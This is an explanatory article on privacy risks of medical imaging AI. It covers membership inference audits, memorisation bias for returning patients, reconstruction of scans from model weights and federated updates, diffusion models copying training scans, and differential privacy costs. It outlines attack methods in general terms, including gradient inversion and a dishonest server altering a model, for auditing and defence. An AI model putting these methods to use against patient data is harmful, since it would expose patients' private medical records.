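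Guépin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew every other record in the training set. In one experiment, this knowledge raised the average AUC from 0.601 to 0.792. The assumption is usually unrealistic, but it would be fairly close to true for someone attacking a model trained on a public collection plus a few private scans.

These criticisms affect how reliable a particular score is. They don't undermine the main result, because Knolle and colleagues chose at random which models were trained on each patient's data. A large, consistent difference in confidence between models trained with and without a patient's data must come from that data.

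### When a patient in the training set comes back

The same difference in confidence can harm patients even without an attack. Many hospitals and screening programmes use AI on the population that supplied its training data. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the women it screens. If a model has memorised a patient's healthy scans, it might be more likely to wrongly classify that patient's next scan as healthy.

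Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, tested whether training on a patient's earlier records changes how a model judges that patient's later ones. They used the MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, two electrocardiogram datasets and a set of emergency department records, and split each returning patient's records into earlier and later ones. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. They then compared how models trained with and without a patient's earlier records judged the later ones, which were never used for training.

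Most of the shifts were small, but for some records the average probability of a finding changed by more than 70 percentage points. As a check, the researchers divided the models into two groups at random, ignoring which patients each was trained on, and found no significant differences between the groups, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the shifts.

How often this happened depended on the type of model. On the emergency records, training on a patient's earlier data significantly changed 2.25% of later predictions by a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The figure was 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression, although the three were about equally accurate. The effect became rarer and weaker over time, but in one electrocardiogram dataset it was still detectable in some records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

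The direction of the error depended on whether the patient's health had changed. When patients returned with a condition absent from their earlier records, models trained on those records were significantly less likely to detect it. Suppose a hospital investigates any case the model rates above 50%. A model that would have given a new heart problem a 60% probability might give it 45% after training on the patient's healthy electrocardiograms, and the hospital would miss it. When patients' health was unchanged, the same models did better than they should have, both at finding disease and at ruling it out.

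The second effect could mislead developers who test a model on patients from its training set. Most returning patients have no new condition, so including them could make the model look more accurate than it is for patients it wasn't trained on and hide its failures on new disease. Developers should keep people from the training set out of the test set, even when their later scans are new, and clinical trials should report results for new conditions separately.

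The number of diagnoses this would affect is still unknown. The researchers calculated the changes in accuracy only for records where they had already detected memorisation, and they deliberately split the data so that the later records contained many new conditions. They describe the number of missed diagnoses in their simulation as modest. The simulation didn't include a doctor, who might have caught the errors, and nobody has yet shown that a patient was harmed. The study didn't test the German system, so it is not evidence that the system has this problem.

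De-identification makes the problem harder to fix, because a hospital may not know which of its patients helped to train a model. It could keep a private list and have doctors read those patients' scans without AI. But the list would itself reveal who was in the training set, and the patients on it would lose whatever benefit the AI offers. The hospital could instead use membership tests to flag affected patients, though it would miss some. (Training with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change a model, reduced memorisation bias in this study. It worked much better when the researchers applied the limit to whole patients rather than single records.)

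### Running an audit before release

The seven-dataset audit recommends that developers assess each patient's risk before releasing a model (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2026). Developers should first write down what membership in the training data would reveal. A brief test may be enough if it reveals only that somebody once visited a large hospital, but a model trained on patients with one stigmatised disease needs a thorough test.

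For the main test, the developer follows the method above and trains many models on random halves of the patients, using the same architecture, image size and training settings as the model they plan to release. They then calculate an AUC for each record, take each patient's highest AUC, and repeat the calculation with the correction for a shared pool.

The number of models matters because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With 100 models trained on a record and 100 trained without it, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. If the models reveal nothing about a patient's 20 scans and the errors are independent, the highest score will be around 0.58. With only ten models of each kind, it will be around 0.75, and the patient will wrongly look exposed. Dividing the models at random, as in the memorisation study, shows how many high scores to expect by chance.

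Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating their audit of all seven datasets would take about 900 hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor. That is feasible for small models, but a hospital can't retrain a large foundation model 200 times. It could still attack the finished model, using patients from the same source whom it had kept out of the training set. This test is weaker because it gives only one result per record, which is too few to measure each patient's risk reliably.

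Even when the developer can retrain the model, it makes sense to also attack the finished model with the tools a real attacker would have. The non-members should include look-alikes of the most exposed scans. Jälkö and colleagues also warn that using one cut-off for all patients produces far more false alarms for some than for others. To correct this, they subtract μ_out from each logit and divide by σ_out before pooling the results. The developer can then follow Guépin and colleagues and retrain on the actual training set with and without each of the few highest-scoring patients.

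| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| How many patients reach an AUC of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the highest score | An average would hide them |
| The same counts with the correction, and with the models divided at random | Shows how much may be bias or chance |
| Scores by diagnosis, patient group and scanner, with the size of each group | Small groups may carry most of the risk |
| False alarms on look-alikes from the same hospital | Shows what a positive result is worth |
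| What the attacker was assumed to have | A full scan, a known diagnosis and a public reference model are different advantages |
| Model size, image size and number of models trained | The results may not hold for a larger version |

AI agents can already do some of this work. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) had three models carry out a written audit that included a simple membership test, and two completed all 36 of their runs correctly. But the test gives only one overall accuracy figure, so automating it would still miss patients like Maria.

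The developer should publish the counts but keep each patient's score private. An attacker could use a list of the most exposed records to choose which patients to try first.

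## Testing whether patient images can be recovered from a model

Model inversion could do more harm than membership inference, because it might give an attacker scans they have never seen. The broadest test of fine-tuned medical models recovered no recognisable scans. Image generators are riskier. Some that were trained on small collections have reproduced many of their training scans almost exactly.

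### Four results called inversion

Researchers use "inversion" for several results that need different access and reveal different things.

| Result | What the attacker needs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A missing attribute | The model, its output for a known patient, and the patient's other details | A likely value, such as a genetic marker |
| A typical image of a class | The model's weights, or many queries | What the model associates with a diagnosis |
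| A training image from a finished model | The weights (for an image generator, its outputs may be enough) | A real patient's scan |
| A training image from training updates | The model and the updates a hospital sends while training it | A real patient's scan |

The idea goes back to 2014, when Fredrikson and colleagues used a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to guess patients' genetic markers from their other details. In 2015 they used a face recognition model to produce a recognisable picture of a person from the person's name.

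The face attack worked because each class in that model was one person, so a typical image of the class looked like that person. A class such as "pneumonia" contains thousands of patients, and a typical image of it need not look like any of them. The warfarin attack may reveal nothing specific to the training data, because a general link between genes and dose also applies to other patients.

Attacks on training updates are mostly limited to federated training, where several hospitals train one model by exchanging updates but not images. Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025) point out in *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* that attackers rarely have these updates in other settings.

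### Searching for an image

Most of these attacks start with random noise and alter it step by step until the model responds to it in the right way. In general form, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

mismatch(x) + λR(x)

The mismatch is the gap between the model's response to x and the response the attacker wants. R penalises images that look unrealistic, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If the attacker is trying to recover a typical pneumonia image, the mismatch is small when the model assigns a high probability of pneumonia to x. In an attack on training updates, it is small when training on x would produce nearly the same update as the one the hospital sent.

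The resulting image can look real without matching any patient's scan, because many different images may produce the same response from the model and R favours the one that looks most like a scan. Some attackers replace R with an image generator, which will produce something that looks like a chest X-ray however little information the model leaks.

In the undergraduate project *Re-identification Risk of Medical Imaging-Based Deep Learning Models*, Lee (2025) attacked four classifiers trained on CheXpert X-rays, using only their weights. Altering noise directly to produce images worked badly, so Lee took a generator already trained on ChestX-ray14 and adjusted it to match each classifier's internal statistics. The attack worked best on a vision transformer that Lee had deliberately overfitted. But the generator could produce realistic X-rays before the attack began, so realistic results aren't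 evidence that the attack recovered training images. Better evidence would be an image that resembles one training scan much more closely than it resembles any scan from patients outside the training set.

In *TLDR*, Suhail, Gupta and Sethi (2026) describe their method for trained classifiers as "training-like" data reconstruction, which is a weaker claim than recovering the training images themselves.

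### What a finished model's weights reveal

The broadest medical test is *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026. It covers seven datasets of X-rays, tissue slides and eye images, and sixteen foundation models, twelve of them specialised for medicine. The attacker has only the parameters (weights) of a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further for a particular task.

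The attack first recovers the embeddings of the training images, then tries to turn the embeddings back into pictures. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) had developed this approach on everyday photographs in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. It works because training can leave the weights close to a weighted sum of contributions from individual examples. The attacker searches for a set of embeddings whose contributions add up to the weights. The search yields thousands of candidates, and grouping similar ones helps pick out the good ones without access to the real images.

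On average, the attack recovered embeddings of X-rays better than those of tissue slides or eye images. But the pictures made from the embeddings weren't recognisable for any of the three. The researchers therefore estimate that the current risk is low.

This is less reassuring about identity than about pictures. Nebbia and colleagues retrieved a patient's other images using only embeddings. An attacker with a named X-ray could compute its embedding and compare it with the recovered ones, without producing a picture. This would work only if the recovered embeddings were accurate enough, and testing whether pictures are recognisable doesn't show whether they are.

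The researchers also found that linear probing consistently stopped the complete attack. In linear probing, a hospital leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple final layer on its own scans. This probably works because the layer stores so little information. If a hospital trains a two-way classifier on 5,000 scans with embeddings of 768 numbers each, the embeddings contain 3.84 million numbers but the layer contains only about 768, so many different sets of patients could produce the same layer.

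The researchers call this defence "future-proof", a claim that is more convincing for thousands of scans than for a handful. Linear probing also does not protect the patients whose scans were used to train the foundation model.

### What training updates reveal

In federated training, each hospital typically sends a central server either a gradient or the result of several gradient updates. A gradient indicates how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on a batch of images. Researchers often assume that the server is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the agreed procedure but tries to reconstruct images from what it receives.

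Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this attack on modern networks under conditions that favour the attacker. Each update came from a single image, and the attacker knew its label. They measured success partly with the structural similarity index,

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

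where μ is an image's average brightness, σ² is how much its brightness varies, and σₓᵧ is how closely the two images vary together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable. Identical images score 1.

| Network | SSIM | What a person could see in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Rough shapes and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Faint traces of colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Faint traces of colour |
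| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost only noise |

The SSIM scores are a poor guide to what leaked. ConvNeXt-T's reconstruction shows no objects, yet it scores nearly as high as Swin-T's. In another experiment from the same paper, a reconstruction that kept recognisable structure scored only 0.054. A team that sets an SSIM pass mark without looking at the images could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

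Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable in modern systems, but they tested everyday photographs. They also excluded attackers who have learned what to expect from similar images, which are plentiful in public X-ray collections.

Medical scans could be easier or harder to recover than other images. According to *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025), scans in one dataset look much alike, which makes the statistics that some networks store more revealing. The paper also notes that medical models usually have few classes, which makes the attack harder, and that hospitals can obscure the gradient by training on several batches before sending an update.

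*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) reports successful reconstructions from batches of several images in more realistic federated settings. Valadi and colleagues object that the medical reconstructions rely heavily on assumptions about anatomy that wouldn't transfer to everyday photographs. This objection should not reassure hospitals, because their images show anatomy.

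Other experiments suggest when the danger is greatest:

- *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) advises that batches of fewer than 32 images are unsafe, though it also finds that some attacks are much weaker if the attacker doesn't know the labels and the network's internal statistics.
- *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that doubling the image resolution hindered an attack more than doubling the batch size.
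- *CENSOR* (2025) found that most attacks succeed only early in training.

A dishonest server can do more by altering the model before sending it out. In a case study in *SoK* (2024), a server did this and then reconstructed chest X-rays and brain MRI images from the participants' updates, even though each participant had trained for five full passes through its data. Valadi and colleagues note that participants can detect such changes by inspecting the model, but a hospital would have to do the inspection.

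These estimates affect real projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated training to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights they exchanged might expose sensitive information, and the project was not extended. The project used tables of patient data, so the evidence from images is little help in judging whether the authority was right.

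### Why image generators memorise scans

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to real scans and the model learns to remove it. To create a scan, the model starts with pure noise and removes it gradually. Latent diffusion models do this with a compressed version of the image, which saves computation.

Removing noise can turn into copying. If a model learned the task perfectly from training scans x₁ to xₙ, its best guess at what lies behind a noisy image z would be a weighted average of those scans:

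guess(z) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−|z − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the amount of noise. It starts large, so many scans contribute to the average. As it shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to the closest training scan, and the model ends up reproducing that scan. A generator produces images of new patients only to the extent that it deviates from this formula.

Large models trained for a long time on few scans come closest to copying their training images. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) lists other conditions that earlier research has linked to copying, including duplicate images and text prompts attached to the training scans.

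A model can leak patient images without an attacker. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company whose brain MRI generator produces a near-replica of a patient's scan in response to an ordinary request.

### How many scans the generators reproduced

*Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2024) trained latent diffusion models on four types of scan, and each model generated as many images as it had trained on. Most results in the table are ranges because the study used two different models for each type of 3D scan.

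| Scans | Number in training set | Training scans reproduced | Synthetic images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT of small areas around coronary plaques | 242 | 40.5–43.8% | 83.1–91.7% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40.2–48.2% | 76.1–87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 24.8–30.8% | 37.3–51.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

On average, the models reproduced 37.2% of their training scans, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies.

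These figures depend on what counts as a copy. The researchers trained a network to turn scans into embeddings, then found each training scan's closest match among scans held out of training. They set the threshold at the similarity that only 5% of these matches exceeded, and counted a synthetic image as a copy if its similarity to a training scan was above that threshold. Some false alarms are inevitable with this method. When the researchers ran it on X-rays that the generator was not trained on, the test wrongly flagged 5.9% of them as memorised. That is far below 32.6%, so false alarms explain only a small part of the result.

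Two experts also graded a sample of the detected copies. Of 50 chest X-rays, one expert considered 6 to be exact copies and the other 13, ignoring changes such as rotation or brightness. They judged most of the rest to be copies with small differences, such as a missing vessel. Of 25 coronary scans, one expert called 16 exact and the other 22. Of 25 brain scans, one found no exact copies and the other found 12. A missing vessel wouldn't necessarily prevent re-identification, since a matching network can use the ribs and the outline of the heart.

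The share of a dataset that models leak also varies between experiments. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models leaked 59% of a coronary dataset and 33% of a knee MRI dataset.

Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the X-rays during training cut the share of training X-rays the model reproduced from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the same as the false alarm rate. However, the resulting images sometimes lacked small structures, and the same treatment made brain scans look unrealistic. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 20,000 X-rays, with the same number of passes through the data, lowered the risk to each patient but exposed more X-rays overall. The share reproduced fell from about 54% to 18%, while the number reproduced rose from about 2,700 to 3,500.

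Dar and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that latent diffusion models memorise more than other generators. In each of the three 3D datasets, a transformer-based generator reproduced more of the training scans (40–58%) than either diffusion model. For chest X-rays, a generative adversarial network, which is trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated, produced no copies beyond the expected false alarms. It would have been the safer choice for these X-rays, and its images were nearly as good as the diffusion model's.

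### Membership tests on image generators

An attacker can detect that a generator was trained on a scan even if the generator never reproduces it. In *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues (2025) added noise to a scan and removed it over a series of steps, then measured how well the model restored the scan. Models tend to restore their training images more accurately than other images. Plain backgrounds are easy for any model to restore and very fine detail is hard, so they compared only areas with a medium amount of detail.

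On chest X-rays from the NIH, the test had an AUC of 0.971. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of images from outside the training set, it identified 40.9% of the training images. On brain MRI, the test had an AUC of 0.926 and identified 32.8% of the training images.

The MRI result is less convincing because the scans from outside the training set all came from a different hospital, so the test may have detected differences between hospitals instead. The X-ray test avoids this problem by choosing both sets at random. But its generator trained on about 3,600 X-rays for 300,000 steps, with 64 images per step, so it processed each X-ray roughly 5,000 times. A generator trained for less time on more scans would probably reveal less.

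This attack also requires access to the individual steps of noise removal. Anyone who downloads the weights has that access, but users of a website that returns only finished images don't.

### Telling a copy from a resemblance

Healthy chests look alike, so a synthetic X-ray can resemble a patient's by chance. Scardace and colleagues define an exact duplicate as an image in which every anatomical structure matches and any differences are harmless, such as uniform blur. In a near-duplicate, some areas differ but the original anatomy is still recognisable.

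SSIM can miss a copy that has shifted by a few pixels, and it is too slow for comparing millions of pairs. Comparing embeddings from models trained on everyday photographs is fast but can miss small anatomical differences. Scardace and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict, from embeddings of brain scans, what the SSIM would be if the images were aligned. A pair counts as an exact duplicate if the predicted score is 0.92 or more, and as a near-duplicate if it is between 0.76 and 0.92.

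The researchers tested the network on 8,780 pairs that three experts had labelled. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false matches, was on average 33 percentage points higher than those of existing methods, and 46 points higher when the images were shifted or distorted. The advantage could be smaller elsewhere, because the test pairs, though new, came from the same real scans as the training pairs. All the synthetic images also came from one generator, which the researchers had pushed to memorise by duplicating scans and giving each a unique prompt.

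A generator might also produce an image of a training patient in a new position, which a copy detector could miss. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025) tested for this in *LCMem*, using four medical datasets and one of celebrity photographs. They set each detection method's threshold to reject 5% of images of new people, then measured how many images it caught.

| Method | Degraded copies | Other images of the same person | Degraded versions of those other images |
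|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 40.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Perceptual hash (a short summary of an image's appearance) | 56.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| SSCD, a standard copy detector | 48.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Siamese patient-matching network | 0.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| LCMem | 69.6% | 43.3% | 20.6% |

SSCD missed more than half of the copies despite an AUC of 0.996 for detecting them, because comparing each new image with the whole training set requires a strict threshold.

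LCMem's results varied widely between datasets. It detected 95.6% of degraded copies from MIMIC-CXR but only 2.6% of those from a collection of skin photographs. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 500 are copies. At the MIMIC-CXR rate, LCMem would remove 478 copies, miss 22 and discard about 475 of the 9,500 new images. If the generator had instead produced new, slightly degraded images of the same patients, LCMem would detect only about a quarter of them.

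### Checks before release

The right tests depend on what the team plans to release.

| Release | What outsiders can do | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of synthetic images | Search those images for a known patient | Every image against every training scan |
| An interface to a generator | Request new images indefinitely | A large sample from many prompts, plus a copy filter on every later output |
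| A generator's weights | Remove the filter and run membership tests | A large sample from many prompts, plus membership tests |
| An interface to a classifier | Compare its outputs for many inputs | Whether outputs reveal sensitive attributes or a recognisable person |
| A classifier's weights | Search for training embeddings and images | Reconstruction from the weights, and whether recovered embeddings match patients |
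| Updates during federated training | Try to reconstruct the images behind them | Gradient inversion with the real batch and image sizes, including early rounds |

Each test needs scans from patients outside the training set, to show how much resemblance arises by chance. A radiologist should look at the closest matches, since a similarity score can't show which details matter. The team should check scans showing rare conditions or unusual implants especially carefully, because a rough copy of a distinctive scan may be enough to identify the patient.

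The team should also confirm that its attack can succeed. It could train a second model on a few dozen scans for far too long and try to recover them. If the attack fails even on that model, its failure on the real one is weak evidence that the real model is safe. Valadi and colleagues found that one of their attacks produced a blank image at ordinary numerical precision but faint, visible structure at higher precision, so a team that tested only at ordinary precision would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

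Sampling can also miss rare copies. If a generator copies a patient once in every 10,000 images, a test of 1,000 images has a 90% chance of finding no copies. Users of a popular generator could produce 10,000 images in a day. A fixed set of synthetic images is safer in this respect because the team can check every image.

These tests also do not check for deliberate theft. Li and colleagues showed that a dishonest insider can hide compressed scans in a model that otherwise works normally.

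A negative result also covers only the attacks that the team tried. The ICML researchers, for example, based their estimate of low risk on the failure of current methods to turn embeddings into pictures, and a better method could change that estimate. If one appears, a team can still restrict or close an interface to its model, but it can't take back weights it has published.

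## Training with differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy (DP) limits what any attack on the finished model can achieve, including attacks not yet invented, whereas a test with known attacks covers only those attacks. DP also makes the model less accurate. In the largest recent chest X-ray study, strict DP lowered the AUC by about 0.05 with the best starting model, and the loss can be far greater in small collections. The limit usually covers a single image, although many patients contribute several, and it does little against an attacker who poisons hundreds of images.

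DP limits only what a model reveals, so it is useful mainly for scans that outsiders can't download.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Take two training sets that are identical except that one includes Maria's X-ray. Private training is partly random, so either set could produce many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

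Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. One record can therefore multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If both numbers were zero, the model could learn nothing from anybody.

Teams usually set δ to about one divided by the number of records. A method that published one randomly chosen scan in full could satisfy this δ, but *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual way of training neural networks with DP doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way.

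Differential privacy has two properties that removing names lacks, according to Ziller, Mueller and colleagues in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*. An attacker can't weaken the guarantee by processing the model further or combining it with outside information. The guarantee also weakens predictably when a hospital reuses its data. If the hospital releases two models trained on the same scans, each with ε = 1, the combined ε is at most 2.

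### How private training works

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how the software updates the model's weights. Each step goes as follows:

1. The software decides at random whether to include each image in the batch, with a small probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each image in the batch. (Ordinary training needs only the average.)
3. It clips each gradient, which means shortening any that is longer than a limit C.
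4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total, and updates the weights.
5. A program called a privacy accountant works out how much of the planned ε the training has used so far.

If gᵢ is the gradient for image i, B is the expected batch size and η is the learning rate, steps 3 and 4 are

clipped gᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / |gᵢ|)

new weights = old weights − (η / B)(Σ clipped gᵢ + noise)

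The noise for each weight has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. In their 2024 study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set C to 1.5 for chest X-rays. If Maria's unusual X-ray produces a gradient of length 6, clipping shortens it to 1.5, while the gradient of length 1 from John's ordinary X-ray is unchanged. With σ = 1, the noise in any one direction is typically as large as the most that Maria's X-ray can contribute, which makes it hard to tell whether her X-ray was in the batch.

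The network may also need changes. Batch normalisation, a common component, mixes information across the images in a batch, so the software can't clip each image's influence separately. The 2024 study replaced it with normalisation that processes each image on its own.

The privacy cost of a training run is roughly proportional to

T q² / σ²

where T is the number of steps. This follows from the accounting formula in *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026). It helps to explain why small collections suffer most. If a hospital has 1,000 images instead of 100,000 and keeps the same batch size, q is 100 times as large. For the same number of passes through the data, T is 100 times smaller, so the privacy cost is about 100 times as high. To compensate, the hospital needs about ten times as much noise.

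### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker looks at a model and guesses whether Maria's X-ray was in the training set. Let S be all the models that would make the attacker guess yes. The definition of DP then becomes a limit on the attack:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The true positive rate is how often the attacker says an X-ray was in the training set when it was, and the false positive rate is how often the attacker says so when it wasn't. The table omits δ, which is tiny for a single image. The third column shows how sure an attacker could become that an X-ray was in the training set after initially putting the probability at 1%.

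| ε per image | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Highest true positive rate for a patient with ten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, even the best possible attack is only slightly better than guessing. Raising ε to 8 removes almost all of the worst-case limit, because adding or removing one record can then change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to e⁸, or about 3,000.

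Real attacks will usually fall well short of these limits, which hold even against an attacker who knows every other training record and sees the result of every training step. Most people who use a hospital's model see only its predictions. A model trained with ε = 8 may therefore resist every known attack, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed.

### Several images of one patient

The last column of the table is for a patient with ten images when the guarantee applies to each image separately. Removing all ten means removing one image ten times, and each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε. The guarantee for the patient is therefore 10ε, and δ grows as well. With ε = 1 per image, the factor for the patient is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

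This matters for real collections such as MIMIC-CXR, which has nearly six images per patient, and the mammogram collection that Knolle and colleagues used in their privacy audit, which has more than 18. They trained some of their models with DP for each record. Stronger protection lowered the attack's success, but with ε = 1, some patients' attack AUCs were higher than the guarantee allows for a single record. This was possible because the guarantee applied to individual records, not to whole patients.

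To protect each patient rather than each image, the software has to sample all of a patient's images together and clip their combined gradient. A cruder method is to keep only one image per patient. Both methods require patient identifiers, which some collections lack. Per-patient protection can still fall short if one person appears under two identifiers, or if relatives have similar scans.

### What it costs in accuracy

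The 2024 study used chest X-rays from University Hospital Aachen (the UKA-CXR collection) and CT scans of patients with and without pancreatic cancer. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) trained models on five chest X-ray collections. The table's 2026 results and the 2024 X-ray results come from models pretrained on MIMIC-CXR.

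| Images | Number used for training | AUC without DP | AUC with ε of 8–9 | AUC with ε of about 1 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKA-CXR | 153,502 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.850 | 2024 |
| Pancreas CT | 975 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 2024 |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 12,000 | 0.943 | 0.912 | 0.905 | 2026 |
| CheXpert | 115,458 | 0.835 | 0.784 | 0.780 | 2026 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 77,870 | 0.794 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 2026 |
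| PadChest | 79,697 | 0.896 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 2026 |
| UKA-CXR | 137,902 | 0.888 | 0.853 | 0.835 | 2026 |

The guarantees apply to single images. For the CT scans, they also apply to whole patients, because each patient had only one scan. The CT guarantee may be weaker than reported, because the researchers calculated the sampling rate as 512 out of 1,625 scans, or 0.31, but only 975 scans were in the training set. If the software drew its batches from those 975, the rate was about 0.53 and the true ε was higher.

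In the 2026 study, the average AUC fell from 0.871 without DP to 0.821 with ε of at most 1. For a typical finding, the private model missed about three more cases out of every 100 patients who had it, and raised about six more false alarms for every 100 who didn't. A hospital might accept these extra errors in a tool that sorts X-rays for a radiologist to read, but not in one used without a radiologist.

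Loosening ε from 1 to 9 recovered only about 0.01 of the lost 0.05, so a team with a similar starting model has little reason to choose a loose ε before trying a strict one. Some of the remaining loss may come from other differences in the training. For example, the researchers randomly flipped and rotated images only when training without DP.

Training fewer weights helped more. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves most of a model unchanged and trains small additions to it, so noise is added to fewer values. With ε of at most 1, this raised the AUC to 0.925 on VinDr-CXR and 0.810 on CheXpert, about halving the drop in AUC on both. Training only the final layer also beat training the whole model in 10 of 12 comparisons, and it stopped the attempts to recover images from a fine-tuned model's weights.

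*Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (2025) reviews 74 medical studies and concludes that models for well-structured imaging tasks can keep their performance, but that strict privacy often causes severe losses elsewhere.

### What pretraining contributes

A model that already recognises lungs and hearts has less to learn from a hospital's own images, so clipping and noise do less damage. The 2026 study compared five starting points, with these average AUCs across the five collections:

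| Starting point | AUC without DP | AUC with ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.521 |
| Labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Unlabelled web images (DINOv3) | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, trained with DP | 0.844 | 0.772 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, trained without DP | 0.871 | 0.821 |

Without DP, the model pretrained on X-rays beats the one pretrained on ImageNet by less than 0.03. With strict DP, its lead is 0.15.

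The comparison slightly favours X-rays because the two models pretrained on MIMIC-CXR had already learned to detect the same five findings. The researchers also gave these models a lower learning rate under DP. Seven of the 100 private training runs did best after a single pass through the data, and all seven started from one of these two models. A hospital should therefore check whether private training improves on the model it downloaded.

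The downloaded model should also suit the hospital's patients. MIMIC-CXR contains patients who came to an emergency department, while UKA-CXR comes mostly from intensive care. When the researchers trained on the other four collections and tested on UKA-CXR, the model pretrained on MIMIC-CXR did slightly worse than the one pretrained on ImageNet (0.662 against 0.674).

The hospital's guarantee doesn't cover the images used for pretraining. In the last row of the table, the patients in MIMIC-CXR have no DP protection, even though the hospital can truthfully report an ε of 1 for its own images. Ziller and colleagues consider it unacceptable to pretrain on medical images that aren't public, because the model could leak them.

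The researchers addressed this by also pretraining a model with DP, at an ε of 7.93 per image. DP pretraining lowered the final AUC by about 0.05, but the model still beat both models pretrained on everyday images when ε was at most 1. DP pretraining seems a sensible choice for organisations that publish starting models, although an ε near 8 gives MIMIC-CXR patients almost no worst-case protection.

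### Very large values of ε

Ziller and colleagues argue that teams can avoid most of the loss in accuracy by choosing a very large ε. They trained models from random weights on RadImageNet (several kinds of scan), HAM10000 (skin photographs) and a set of liver CT scans. For the first two, they measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

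| Task | Images | Measure | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Enormous ε | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet diagnosis | 1.3 million | MCC | 0.650 | 0.688 | 0.708 (ε = 10¹²) | 0.718 |
| Skin lesions needing treatment | 10,015 | MCC | 0.156 | 0.375 | 0.520 (ε = 10⁹) | 0.517 |
| Outlining the liver | 131 | Dice | 0.428 | 0.747 | 0.912 (ε = 10⁹) | 0.916 |
| Outlining liver tumours | 131 | Dice | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.297 (ε = 10⁹) | 0.284 |

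Strict differential privacy made the tumour model useless, while ε = 10⁹ did not measurably reduce its performance. But ε = 10⁹ is worthless as a formal guarantee. Ziller and colleagues point out in their 2023 preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, that this guarantee is weaker than that of ε = 1 by a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

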